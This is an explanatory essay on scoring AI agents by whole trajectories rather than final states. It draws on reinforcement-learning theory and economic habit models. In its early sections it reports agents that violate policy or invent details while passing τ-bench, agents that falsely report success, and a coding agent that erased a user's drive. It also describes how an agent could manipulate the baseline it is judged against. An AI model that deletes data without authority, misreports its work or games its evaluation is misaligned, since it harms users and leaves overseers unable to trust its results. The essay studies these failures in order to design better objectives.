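# Specifying AI objectives over trajectories rather than outcome states

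## What does it mean to score a trajectory instead of an outcome?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and looks at the results before acting again. Training or testing an agent requires an objective, which is a function that gives each run a numerical score. An outcome objective depends only on the state of the world at the end of the run, while a trajectory objective can depend on anything that happened during it. The two scores can differ when an agent does damage and then repairs it, or when it reaches the right result by means that nobody would have allowed.

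Economists make the same distinction when they study people, whose satisfaction with a wage or a house depends partly on what they had before. They developed much of the mathematics, some of it before computers existed.

### An agent told to free disk space

Suppose a company tells an agent to free 30 gigabytes on a shared disk. The disk holds a 30-gigabyte cache of temporary files and a 40-gigabyte archive of old records. In the clean run, the agent clears only the cache. In the detour, it deletes the archive first. An employee's job that needs the archive starts a minute later and crashes. The agent then restores the archive from a backup and clears the cache instead.

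| | Clean run | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Agent clears the cache; colleague's job starts | Agent deletes the archive; colleague's job starts and crashes |
| Step 2 | Agent waits; the job finishes | Agent restores the archive |
| Step 3 | Agent waits | Agent clears the cache |
| Disk at the end | Archive present, 30 GB freed | Archive present, 30 GB freed |

The vocabulary for describing such runs comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. At each step the agent faces a state, a description of the world at that moment. Here the state lists the files on the disk and the jobs now running. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. A trajectory is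 the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the history is the part that has already happened when the agent makes a choice. A policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take, given the state or the history.

Both runs end in the same state, with the archive in place, the cache gone and no job running, so every function of the final state gives them the same score. A richer description of the final state that included the colleague's missing results would separate them. Adding a record of the past to the state in this way is called state augmentation.

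A designer can rarely know in advance which run a policy will produce. Suppose the colleague starts the job during the gap one time in four, and the company values deleting first and restoring later at 10 when nobody needs the archive and at −30 when the job crashes. That policy is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−30) = 0 on average, compared with 10 for clearing the cache. This probability-weighted average is the policy's expected utility. Utility can be assigned to whole trajectories as well as to final states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences over trajectories and over lotteries between them. The preferences must rank every pair and contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third possibility must never reverse their order, and some mixture of the best and worst of three options must be exactly as good as the middle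 one. Under these four conditions, a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees a utility function on trajectories whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order as the preferences.

Cases similar to the detour occur in current practice. τ-bench is a widely used test in which a language-model agent serves the simulated customers of an airline and a shop. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) notes that its reward is based on the state of the database. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined the runs that τ-bench counts as successes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded, four times on each task, then had GPT-5 compare the transcripts with the company's written policy and the data the agent had seen. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation, such as an action against policy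 or a made-up detail in a message to the customer. GPT-5 had solved 58% of the shop tasks on all four attempts, but once the researchers disqualified runs with violations, no model managed more than 24%. The count is strict, since leaving a customer's question unanswered is enough to disqualify a run, and GPT-5 was judging its own runs as well as those of the other models. The results support the claim that agents often reach a correct database through a bad procedure, but they do not measure how much harm the bad procedures would have done.

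Real deletions can go worse than the detour. In November 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, asked its agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent ran a command that erased the whole D: drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) lists the loss as irreversible. An outcome objective that covered the whole drive would have registered the loss, but only after it was too late to help the user.

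### A ladder of objectives

Objectives differ in how much of the trajectory they can take into account. On the lowest rung is a score on the final state. Write τ for the trajectory, $s_T$ for its last state, and $V$ for the value of the run:

$$V(\tau) = u(s_T)$$

Let $u$ be the number of gigabytes freed, minus 100 if the archive is missing. Both runs score 30.

One rung up is the discounted sum of rewards, the usual objective in reinforcement learning:

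$$V(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $r$ is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends with the archive in place and 30 gigabytes free, −5 for each step that ends with the archive missing, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for the clean run and −5 + 0 + 0.81 = −4.19 for the detour.

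So the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning is already a trajectory objective, and it can give the two runs different scores. Scoring only the final state is the special case in which every reward before the last is zero and γ is 1. But the ordinary objective is a restricted kind of trajectory objective because it is separable, meaning that its value is a weighted sum of values given to each moment on its own. The textbook chapter expresses this as a recursion, in which the return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. What the agent has already earned or lost therefore doesn't affect which action is best now. Once the archive is gone, the agent in the detour has the same reasons to restore it as an agent that found the disk in that condition.

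On the third rung the past changes the value of the present:

$$V(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(h_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$$

The only change is that the reward now depends on the history $h_t$. Suppose the penalty for a missing archive grows with the number of earlier steps at which colleagues could use it, because they have built their work around it. The same deletion from the same disk then incurs a small penalty on the first day and a large one after a year. (Habit models in economics have the same structure, with consumption in place of the archive.) A list of files and running jobs may therefore be enough to predict how the disk will change next, but not to judge a deletion.

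A designer can specify more on the third rung than on the second. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some orderings of trajectories match no Markov reward. They illustrate the general problem with a robot on a grid that must keep moving in one direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the robot's position, a Markov reward function gives the same reward for a step left from a given square whether the robot has been going left or up, so it cannot single out the robots that never turn.

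Bowling and colleagues identified when preferences over trajectories can be expressed with a Markov reward. Any utility function on trajectories can be written as a sum of rewards, where the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the trajectory so far. But computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward to suffice, the preferences must meet a fifth condition. When the same first step is added before two possible continuations, it may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor, which acts as the discount, but it may not reverse their order. A promise can reverse the order. If the agent has told a colleague that the archive will stay, keeping it is better than deleting it, but if the agent has said nothing, deleting it may be better. Many people judge this way, and their preferences therefore violate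 the fifth condition.

The top rung is a rule about conduct, such as "ask before deleting". The detour breaks it at the first action, and would have broken it even if no colleague had needed the archive. Cao and colleagues write rules of this kind as a quantity that equals 1 if every action in the run complies with the policy and 0 otherwise, and a 0 disqualifies the run whatever else it achieved. A penalty is weaker, because an agent that loses 5 points for each unauthorised deletion will still delete when the freed space is worth 6. The rule also differs from an objective to minimise unauthorised deletions by anyone. An agent with that objective will make one itself to stop another program from making two, which the rule forbids. Rules need careful drafting, though. Read literally, "ask before deleting" also disqualifies the clean run, because the agent cleared the cache without asking,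 so a usable version has to exempt temporary files.

Tests used in practice often score both the outcome and the trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example for an agent that handles refunds. The test checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed at the end, that the agent verified the customer's identity along the way, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.

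### The case for scoring outcomes

There are good reasons to score only the outcome where possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises that reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In its chess example, a program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game, so the designer should reward only the win. The same chapter also suggests giving a robot arm a small penalty at each step for jerky movement, which scores how the arm does its task, so the advice is less strict than it sounds. Similarly, Anthropic reports that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of, and that it is often better to grade what the agent produced.

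This objection applies most strongly to a script, which demands one path, and much less to a prohibition, which rules out only a few. Scoring only the agent's conduct would be no improvement either, because a grader needs the final state to catch an agent that wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes this fault, the opposite of the one Cao and colleagues found, in agents that close a conversation by reporting success when the database shows that the task has failed.

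The harder cases are those where the final state is better but the path to it is not. A commenter on *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay comparing scores on worlds with scores on histories, gives an extreme example in which everyone is killed and replaced with different, happier people. If utility depends only on the resulting world, it favours the replacement. Another commenter replied that utility could depend on the entire history of states, which amounts to scoring the trajectory instead of the outcome.

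### Three problems, and why economists have evidence on them

Whether the move up is worth making depends on how it affects three problems. The first is irreversible side effects, since an agent may destroy something during its task that no later action can restore. The second is abandoned plans. An agent whose valuations shift over time may drop a plan halfway, after using time and resources on it but before getting the benefits. The third is manipulation of the standard of judgement. An agent scored against a baseline or a person's preferences may be able to raise its score more easily by changing the baseline or the person than by doing better work. The third-rung objective for the disk is already open to this kind of manipulation. If it penalises deleting the archive more heavily the longer colleagues have been able to use it, the agent can reduce the penalty by making the archive hard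 to reach from the start.

People already have objectives that depend on the past. They grow used to what they consume, and they judge gains and losses from a reference point, so economists have studied how such valuations affect choices over time. Economists have also long studied people who fail to follow through on their plans. Bowling and colleagues cite the usual example of someone who prefers 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, but takes the 100 dollars when the hundredth day arrives. The way a person discounts delay can cause this reversal even if habit and memory play no part, so an abandoned plan does not by itself show that the person's objective depends on the past. The economic evidence on irreversible damage is less direct, and mostly concerns how much more people mind losing something than never having had it. An AI agent need not share this psychology, but the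 same mathematics applies whenever its designer writes down an objective of the same form.

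## Can the past be written into the present state, and is the distinction then empty?

The clean run and the detour leave the same files on the disk, but a more detailed description of the final state would distinguish them. Programmers add such detail when a reward depends on the past, a technique called state augmentation. If it always works, every trajectory objective is an outcome objective for a sufficiently detailed outcome, and the choice between the two may only be about what the state description includes.

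### A flag for the deleted archive

Suppose the company adds a requirement to the disk task. Before finishing, the agent must write to its colleagues if it deleted the archive at any point, and must not bother them otherwise. The last action then earns one of four rewards:

| | Agent writes | Agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the archive earlier | 5 | −5 |
| It never deleted the archive | −1 | 0 |

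When the agent chooses whether to write or stay silent, the disk holds the same files after either run and no job is running. But it is best to write after the detour and stay silent after the clean run, so no reward that depends only on the disk and the action can be right in both cases.

Now add one number to the state, a flag $d$ for "deleted". It starts at 0, and the program updates it after each step:

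$$d_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_t = 1 \text{ or } a_t \text{ deletes the archive} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The flag stays at 0 in the clean run, but in the detour it becomes 1 at the first step and remains 1 when the agent restores the archive. If the state is the pair $(s_t, d_t)$, the table above defines a Markov reward, and the usual methods of reinforcement learning apply to it unchanged. The program can compute the new flag from the old flag and the latest action, so it can discard the rest of the record.

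The program needs the flag here because what happened earlier changes which later action is best. A fixed penalty for deletion would not have needed one, because the program could apply it at the moment of deletion.

### How much the state has to remember

One flag was enough for this rule, but the method that works for every rule is to put the whole history into the state. The reward for each step can then be the change that step makes to the utility of the trajectory so far. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that this works for any representation that keeps different beginnings of a trajectory distinct, which in effect means that it retains the whole history.

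Keeping the full history in the state can make the state space enormous. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) puts its size at up to the order of $(|S|+|A|)^H$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of the history. Suppose the disk is described only by whether the archive is there, whether the cache is there and whether a job is running, which gives 8 states, and suppose the agent has 4 actions. Ten steps make a history of 20 entries, each a state or an action, and 12 to the power 20 is about 4 × 10²¹. Adding the flag instead only doubles the number of states, from 8 to 16. The difference matters for learning as well as storage, because an agent that treats every history as a new situation almost never meets the same situation twice.

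Other objectives need a little more than a flag. A penalty that grows with the number of days colleagues have had the archive needs a counter. Pitis's agent, which combines goals with different discount factors, needs one extra number per goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues study a running total, which they call a stock, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). With a stock, an agent can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range. If the company wants between 30 and 40 gigabytes freed, for instance, the value of deleting one more file depends on how much the agent has already freed.

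In these examples, someone guessed which parts of the history to record. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives this from the preferences, for decisions over a fixed number of periods. Two histories merge if they end in the same physical state, every plan from there on has the same value after either, and they still match after every possible next step. In the notice example, a history with one deletion merges with a history with three. A history with no deletion stays separate, because writing is worth −1 after it and 5 after the others. For each condition of the disk at the last choice, two classes of history remain, and the flag records which one applies.

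Haskell proves that no other summary that supports the same step-by-step evaluation can be coarser. The result requires well-behaved preferences, including dynamic consistency, which means that the decision-maker still prefers the planned action when the time comes. The summary may still be large, because someone who cares about every detail of the past will need to store every detail.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility over histories

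An objective that can depend on the whole history can be made to fit any behaviour. Rohin Shah made this point in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will be rational, so they will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerously.

Take any policy π that picks a definite action after each history, however pointless the actions are. Then define a utility function on trajectories:

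$$U(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t) \text{ at every step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy π scores 1 with certainty, and any policy with some chance of acting differently scores less on average. So π is the best policy for this utility function, whatever π does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. An agent that repeatedly creates and deletes the same empty file would also be optimal for a utility function built this way.

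A function of the final state can't single out the file-shuffling agent in this way. If the agent finishes with the file deleted, the disk looks as it would have if the agent had done nothing, so the two policies must get the same score. A Markov reward can tell them apart. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a reward of 0 for any action on an approved list for the current state and −1 for every other action. If "create" is approved when the file is absent and "delete" when it is present, shuffling the file becomes optimal. The emptiness objection therefore also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, as long as the question is only whether some reward fits one observed behaviour.

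### The pizza customer

A money pump is supposed to show that some behaviour is irrational whatever the agent wants. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) takes up a well-known example that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2017. A customer holding an onion pizza will pay one cent to swap it for pineapple, another cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, and a third to swap mushroom for onion. After three trades the customer has an onion pizza again and three cents less, and the cycle can repeat. A customer who ranked the pizzas without a cycle could not lose money this way.

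The argument assumes that the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table. Byrnes replies that the customer may have no preference about pizza and may instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. If so, the customer has spent 99 cents on something they enjoy, and the behaviour serves their preferences well. An observer can't tell from the trades alone which preference the customer has.

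Byrnes gives good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to care about the future. But an agent may also care about the course of events, and Byrnes builds a proposal for shutdown on this. AI Impacts disagrees with Shah's conclusion, holding that coherence arguments still give reason to expect pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even though they don't strictly imply such behaviour.

In a later argument in the same debate, the customer keeps the cyclic tastes and gains only a memory of earlier trades. The customer refuses any trade that, combined with the earlier ones, would guarantee a loss. The first two trades go through. The third would return the onion pizza at a total cost of three cents, so the customer refuses it and the pump stops.

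The rule limits the loss, but the customer has still paid two cents and ended up with a mushroom pizza, which the customer ranks below the original onion pizza. A stricter rule, to refuse any pizza ranked below one held earlier, would stop the trading after one swap, leaving the customer with a pineapple pizza, which the customer prefers to onion. Under either rule, the customer's choices depend on a record of past trades, even though the customer's tastes concern only pizzas. Resistance to exploitation is therefore weak evidence that an agent ranks final states consistently.

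### Conditions that restrict which histories count

The expected-utility theorem does not specify what an outcome is. It applies equally well to pizzas, disks and complete histories, so the content has to come from further restrictions on the preferences. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) work out what several increasingly strong restrictions imply. They start from preferences over trajectories that already satisfy the four conditions for expected utility.

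| Extra condition | Utility of a trajectory | Disk example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole trajectory | An old deletion can decide whether to write to colleagues |
| Memorylessness: from a given state, the past never changes which future is better | $r + m \times$ (utility of the remaining steps), with $m > 0$ | A crash can halve the value of all later work |
| Additivity: the past never changes how much better one future is than another | Sum of the rewards | A crash costs a fixed amount, and later work keeps its full value |
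| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | $\phi(\text{last state}) - \phi(\text{first state})$ | The clean run and the detour tie |

Each step has its own $r$ and $m$, so a memoryless preference needs two numbers per possible step instead of one per possible trajectory. In ordinary discounting, $m$ equals γ at every step. The last row is an outcome objective because every run of a given task starts in the same state, so φ of the last state determines the ranking. The table therefore makes the distinction between outcomes and trajectories definite, provided that the description of the state is fixed first. The rule about notices violates memorylessness if the state includes only files and jobs, but adding the flag to the state removes the violation.

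Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a similar formula from seven axioms. In that formula, the multiplier may vary with the state and the action, and may exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Pitis's example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that switch paths are also assigned values. These values satisfy all seven axioms, but no three-state model with a fixed discount factor below 1 can reproduce them.

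There is always a fixed-discount reward that gives the best policy its correct value, but it may rank inferior policies in the wrong order. This is a practical defect because an agent that is still learning chooses among inferior policies.

Bowling and colleagues removed the assumption that the environment itself is Markov. For a first step $e$ and two continuations $A$ and $B$, their fifth condition reads:

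$$u(e \cdot A) - u(e \cdot B) = \gamma(e)\,[u(A) - u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(e) \le 1$$

The notice example shows a violation. Let $A$ be writing to colleagues and $B$ be staying silent, both starting with the disk in good order. With no earlier deletion, the difference between $A$ and $B$ is −1 − 0 = −1. After a deletion and a restoration, it is 5 − (−5) = 10. The multipliers for those two steps would need a product of −10, which is impossible if both are between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues showed that memorylessness is their fifth condition with multipliers above 1 allowed, and that additivity is the case where every multiplier equals 1. The three papers start from different objects of preference but arrive at closely related formulas.

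These results bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In their recent overview, *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as a language whose meaning lies in the preferences it expresses, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing. They restate the theorem of Bowling and colleagues and highlight one of its assumptions, that one policy is better than another if its results are always better from some time on. They regard this as a natural choice among several.

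*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) changes the conditions themselves, keeping memorylessness but dropping continuity, the condition that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. An absolute rule against unauthorised deletion breaks continuity. Suppose the best option is freeing 40 gigabytes lawfully, the middle one is freeing 30 lawfully, and the worst is an unauthorised deletion. Any gamble with a chance of the deletion, however small, is worse than the middle option, so no gamble matches it. Without continuity, each step earns a list of numbers instead of a single one, and the lists are compared in dictionary order, so the second entry matters only if the first entries tie. A designer can put violations first and gigabytes second, so that no amount of disk space makes up for a violation.

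### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Shah's construction fits a utility function to one behaviour, but fitting a reward to a set of acceptable behaviours is harder. Abel and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. In an archive version of their example, an agent visits server A and then server B, each of which holds a copy of the same archive, and keeps or deletes each copy. The company wants exactly one copy to survive and doesn't mind which. The state includes only which server the agent is visiting.

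Write $x$ for the extra reward from deleting instead of keeping at A, and $y$ for the same at B, after any discount. Compared with keeping both copies, the four policies are worth:

| | Keep at B | Delete at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep at A** | 0 | $y$ |
| **Delete at A** | $x$ | $x + y$ |

Deleting only at A must beat deleting both, so $x > x + y$ and $y$ is negative. Deleting only at B must beat keeping both, so $y$ is positive. No reward can satisfy both. This follows from Skalse and Abate's general result that a Markov reward determines a set of best actions for each state separately, and that every combination of these actions is optimal. A flag for "deleted at A" removes the conflict because it splits server B into two states in which the reward can favour different actions.

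Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what companies want from their software, but the result shows that tasks without a suitable reward aren't confined to a few contrived examples. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

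### What might have happened instead

All of this assumes that a trajectory contains everything relevant to judging it. Pitis doubts that, because people also consider what could have happened. Suppose two agents each delete an archive at night and restore it a minute later, and no job starts in either case. Nobody ever works at night on the first disk, but on the second there was a one in four chance that a colleague would start a job during the gap. Most people would call the second agent reckless, but the two trajectories are identical, so a utility function on them must give both the same score.

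Expected utility deals with part of the problem, because a designer who averages over all possible runs counts the risk. With the values used earlier, deleting first and restoring later is worth 10 on the first disk and an average of 0 on the second.

The difficulty returns when people train an agent on human preferences between individual finished runs. Pitis points out that a judge of a run that narrowly avoided trouble has to guess how the agent would have behaved if the trouble had occurred. Judges who guess differently may rank the same two runs in opposite orders, and without further assumptions such rankings need not satisfy the conditions for expected utility. Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects, which pair a starting state with a complete policy for what follows, and so include the dangers that the agent happened to escape. But Pitis concedes that people find it hard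 to express preferences between prospects, since nobody ever gets to choose between two policies that start from different states.

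## How does past consumption change what people value?

The standard economic model of choice over time keeps no record of the past. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937, in a five-page article on another problem. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, and imagined them spreading the income over time in order to do so. The model is a discounted sum of the satisfaction from each period's consumption $c_t$:

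$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t\, u(c_t)$$

This objective is separable, so a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight can't depend on where they ate last night. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses this example to show how strong the assumption is, and notes that the economists behind the model doubted it too. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and later wrote that the wine someone drank yesterday can affect their choice between wine and milk today. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over an endless future imply some impatience, but Koopmans also saw no clear reason why goods consumed in different periods could not affect each other's value. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success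 to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

### The habit stock

Habit models change what goes into $u$. People compare their consumption with what they are used to, and only the excess gives satisfaction:

$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t\, u(c_t - \theta h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,h_t + \delta\, c_t$$

The habit stock $h$ is a running average of past consumption. The strength θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the habit that a person subtracts from present consumption. When θ = 0, the model reduces to Samuelson's. The fade rate δ is the share of the old habit that recent consumption replaces each period. When δ = 1, the habit is last period's consumption.

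Adding the habit stock to the state is an example of state augmentation. A single number is enough because the weight on past consumption shrinks by the same factor each period. If people instead compared their current consumption with their average over the last twelve months, the state would have to include all twelve monthly figures, because each update drops the oldest one.

Suppose a person has 12 units to consume over three periods, with no habit at the start and no discounting (δ = 1). Satisfaction in each period is the square root of that period's consumption minus half of the previous period's (θ = ½).

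| Consumption | After subtracting half of last period's | Score with habit | Score without habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 2 | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 2.5, 3 | 5.05 | 5.97 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 5, 1.5, 1 | 4.46 | 5.97 |

The rising and falling paths contain the same amounts, so they are equally good without habit. When habit is included, the rising path is the best of the three and the falling path is the worst.

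A path that rises even more steeply scores higher. An extra unit in the first period raises the habit, so keeping the second period as satisfying as before takes another half unit, which in turn requires a quarter unit in the third. A unit of satisfying consumption therefore takes 1.75 units in total if it comes in the first period, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The best plan is to consume about 1.75, 3.26 and 6.99, for a score of 5.18. Part of the steepness comes from the short horizon, since consumption in the last period doesn't increase the amount needed later.

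A rising path isn't always best for someone with a habit. If the same person starts out used to 8 units, the best plan is to consume about 4.73, 3.36 and then 3.91 units. They need a large amount at first to stay above the level set by their habit, and can consume less afterwards.

### Other people's consumption, and habits that people fail to foresee

In the example, the person's own past consumption sets the habit, which economists call an internal habit. An external habit depends on what other people have been consuming, so nobody can lower their own by consuming less. Suppose many identical people each have 12 units, and each person's satisfying consumption is what they consume minus half of what each of the others consumed last period. If each person spreads satisfying consumption evenly over time, they all consume 2.82, 4.24 and 4.94 units, for a score of 5.04. They would score 5.18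 if they all consumed less at the start, but no individual has a reason to do so alone.

People also differ in how well they foresee their habits. Frederick and colleagues describe projection bias, in which people expect their tastes to change in the right direction but by too little. In a simple version, someone with habit $h_{\text{now}}$ predicts the satisfaction from consuming $c$ under a later habit $h$ as

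$$\tilde u(c; h) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c; h) + \alpha\, u(c; h_{\text{now}})$$

At α = 0 the person's prediction is correct, and at α = 1 they expect to feel as they do now. Someone with α = 1 who starts with no habit would plan to consume 4 units in each of the three periods. They would expect a total score of 6 but get 4.83. At α = ½, they would expect a score of 1.71 from the second period's 4 units but get 1.41.

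### From demand to addiction and share prices

In 1970, Robert Pollak built a formal model of habits to explain how demand changes over time. Suppose a household's meat purchases each month equal half of last month's plus an amount that depends on the price. If a price rise lowers that amount from 5 kilograms to 4, purchases fall from 10 kilograms to 9 in the first month, then to 8.5, and eventually to 8, so the lasting response is twice the immediate one. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* showed by counterexample that a single "long-run" utility function cannot always explain these settled purchases, as economists had hoped it would. Even after people have adjusted, there may be no fixed ranking of goods that accounts for what they buy.

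Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal applied the same idea in 1973 to how much a whole economy should save. They asked whether high consumption today makes people want more in the near future or only much later, and called the first case adjacent complementarity. Later work found that it can change the best plan. *Intertemporally dependent preferences and optimal dynamic behavior* (Mitra and Nishimura, 2006) describes economies in which the best plan fluctuates forever, although a model in which past consumption doesn't affect later wants predicts a steady approach to a fixed level.

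Becker and Murphy applied the idea to tobacco, alcohol and heroin in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Research on harmful addictions usually finds tolerance (the same dose satisfies less after heavy use) and reinforcement (use now leads to more use later). The formula above can produce both. A person with no habit gets a satisfaction of 2 from 4 units, and a fifth unit adds 0.24. A person whose habit subtracts 2 units gets only 1.41 from the same 4 units, but a fifth adds 0.32.

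In Becker and Murphy's model, people foresee all this and plan accordingly. They add the future harm to the market price of a dose, as in the full prices above. Past use raises present use if

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here $S$ is the stock of past consumption and σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The term $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how much the stock raises the value of another dose, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how fast the damage from the stock accelerates. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction. Less obviously, people whose habits fade quickly are also more prone to it, because the future harm from a dose is then short-lived. If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold level of use. People slightly above it use more and more, while those slightly below it drift towards giving up. Becker and Murphy use this to explain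 why people tend to smoke either a lot of cigarettes or none.

The model predicts that smokers will cut down before an expected price rise, because a habit kept up until then will be expensive to maintain. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that earlier evidence for this was fragile. They also found that consumption fell when US states announced cigarette taxes that had passed but not yet taken effect. Smokers evidently look ahead, but this doesn't establish perfect foresight, because a smoker who underestimated the strength of the habit might also cut down.

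Economists have used habits to explain the equity premium puzzle. Shares have earned far more than safe bonds, and the gap is too large for ordinary caution to explain, given how little total consumption varies. Constantinides (1990), in *Habit Formation*, showed that habit can make people much more averse to risk without making them equally unwilling to shift consumption over time. If someone has long consumed 10 units and subtracts 80% of that as habit, only 2 units give satisfaction, and a cut of 1 unit removes half of them. Andrew Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, found that external habits can also produce a premium as large as the historical one, for some parameter values. But Chapman (2002), in *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, found that the success of Constantinides's model depends on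 data from before 1948, when consumption growth behaved very differently.

All these models assume some formula for habit. Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, identified which patterns of choice justify a linear one such as $u(c - \theta h)$, using compensation that weans a person off a habit. In the three-period example, someone used to 4 units needs 2 extra units in the first period to be as satisfied as someone with no habit. Those 2 units add to the person's habit, so they also need 1 extra unit in the second period and half a unit in the third. With these extra units, the person ranks all plans as someone without the habit would. An observer can therefore test the formula, at least in principle, by comparing choices. He, Dyer and Butler (2013), in *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models*, extended such conditions to satiation,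 in which past consumption reduces the desire for more. For example, someone who ate Italian food last night may want it less tonight.

### How strong habits are and how fast they fade

Researchers often estimate θ by estimating how much of the growth in consumption in one period carries over into the next. If θ is 0.6, a 10% rise in consumption should lead to a further rise of about 6% in the next period, other things being equal, compared with only 1% if θ is 0.1.

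In *Habit formation in consumption*, Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017) collected 597 estimates of the strength of habit formation from 81 published studies. The mean estimate was 0.4, but it was about 0.6 in studies of whole economies and about 0.1 in studies of individual households. The difference was still 0.5 after they controlled for 30 features of the studies, including the country, data frequency and estimation method.

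An earlier version of *Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015), which covered 567 estimates, found no sign that journals favoured particular results. It also found less evidence of habit in monthly data, possibly because of durable goods. Someone who buys shoes this month rarely buys another pair next month, so purchases fall after a rise even if the person has grown used to new shoes. Errors in household records can have a similar effect. If a family overstates its spending one year, measured growth is too high that year and too low the next, which lowers the estimate of θ. In national totals, by contrast, growth can carry over without any habit if some households react to news later than others. Each of these effects would widen the gap between studies of household records and studies of national totals.

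Zhou (2020), in *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, used hypothetical choices instead of spending records to study habits. Americans recruited online, 359 in the first round and 139 in a second, compared imaginary universes that differed only in how much they had spent in the past, and said which would give them the better future experience. In one comparison, they had spent either $2,000 a month more than their usual $5,000 for as long as they could remember, or $4,000 a month more for only the last year. Someone whose habits fade by more than half in a year should prefer the steady extra spending, because it leaves them with the smaller habit. Follow-up questions narrowed the range of possible rates at which each person's habits fade.

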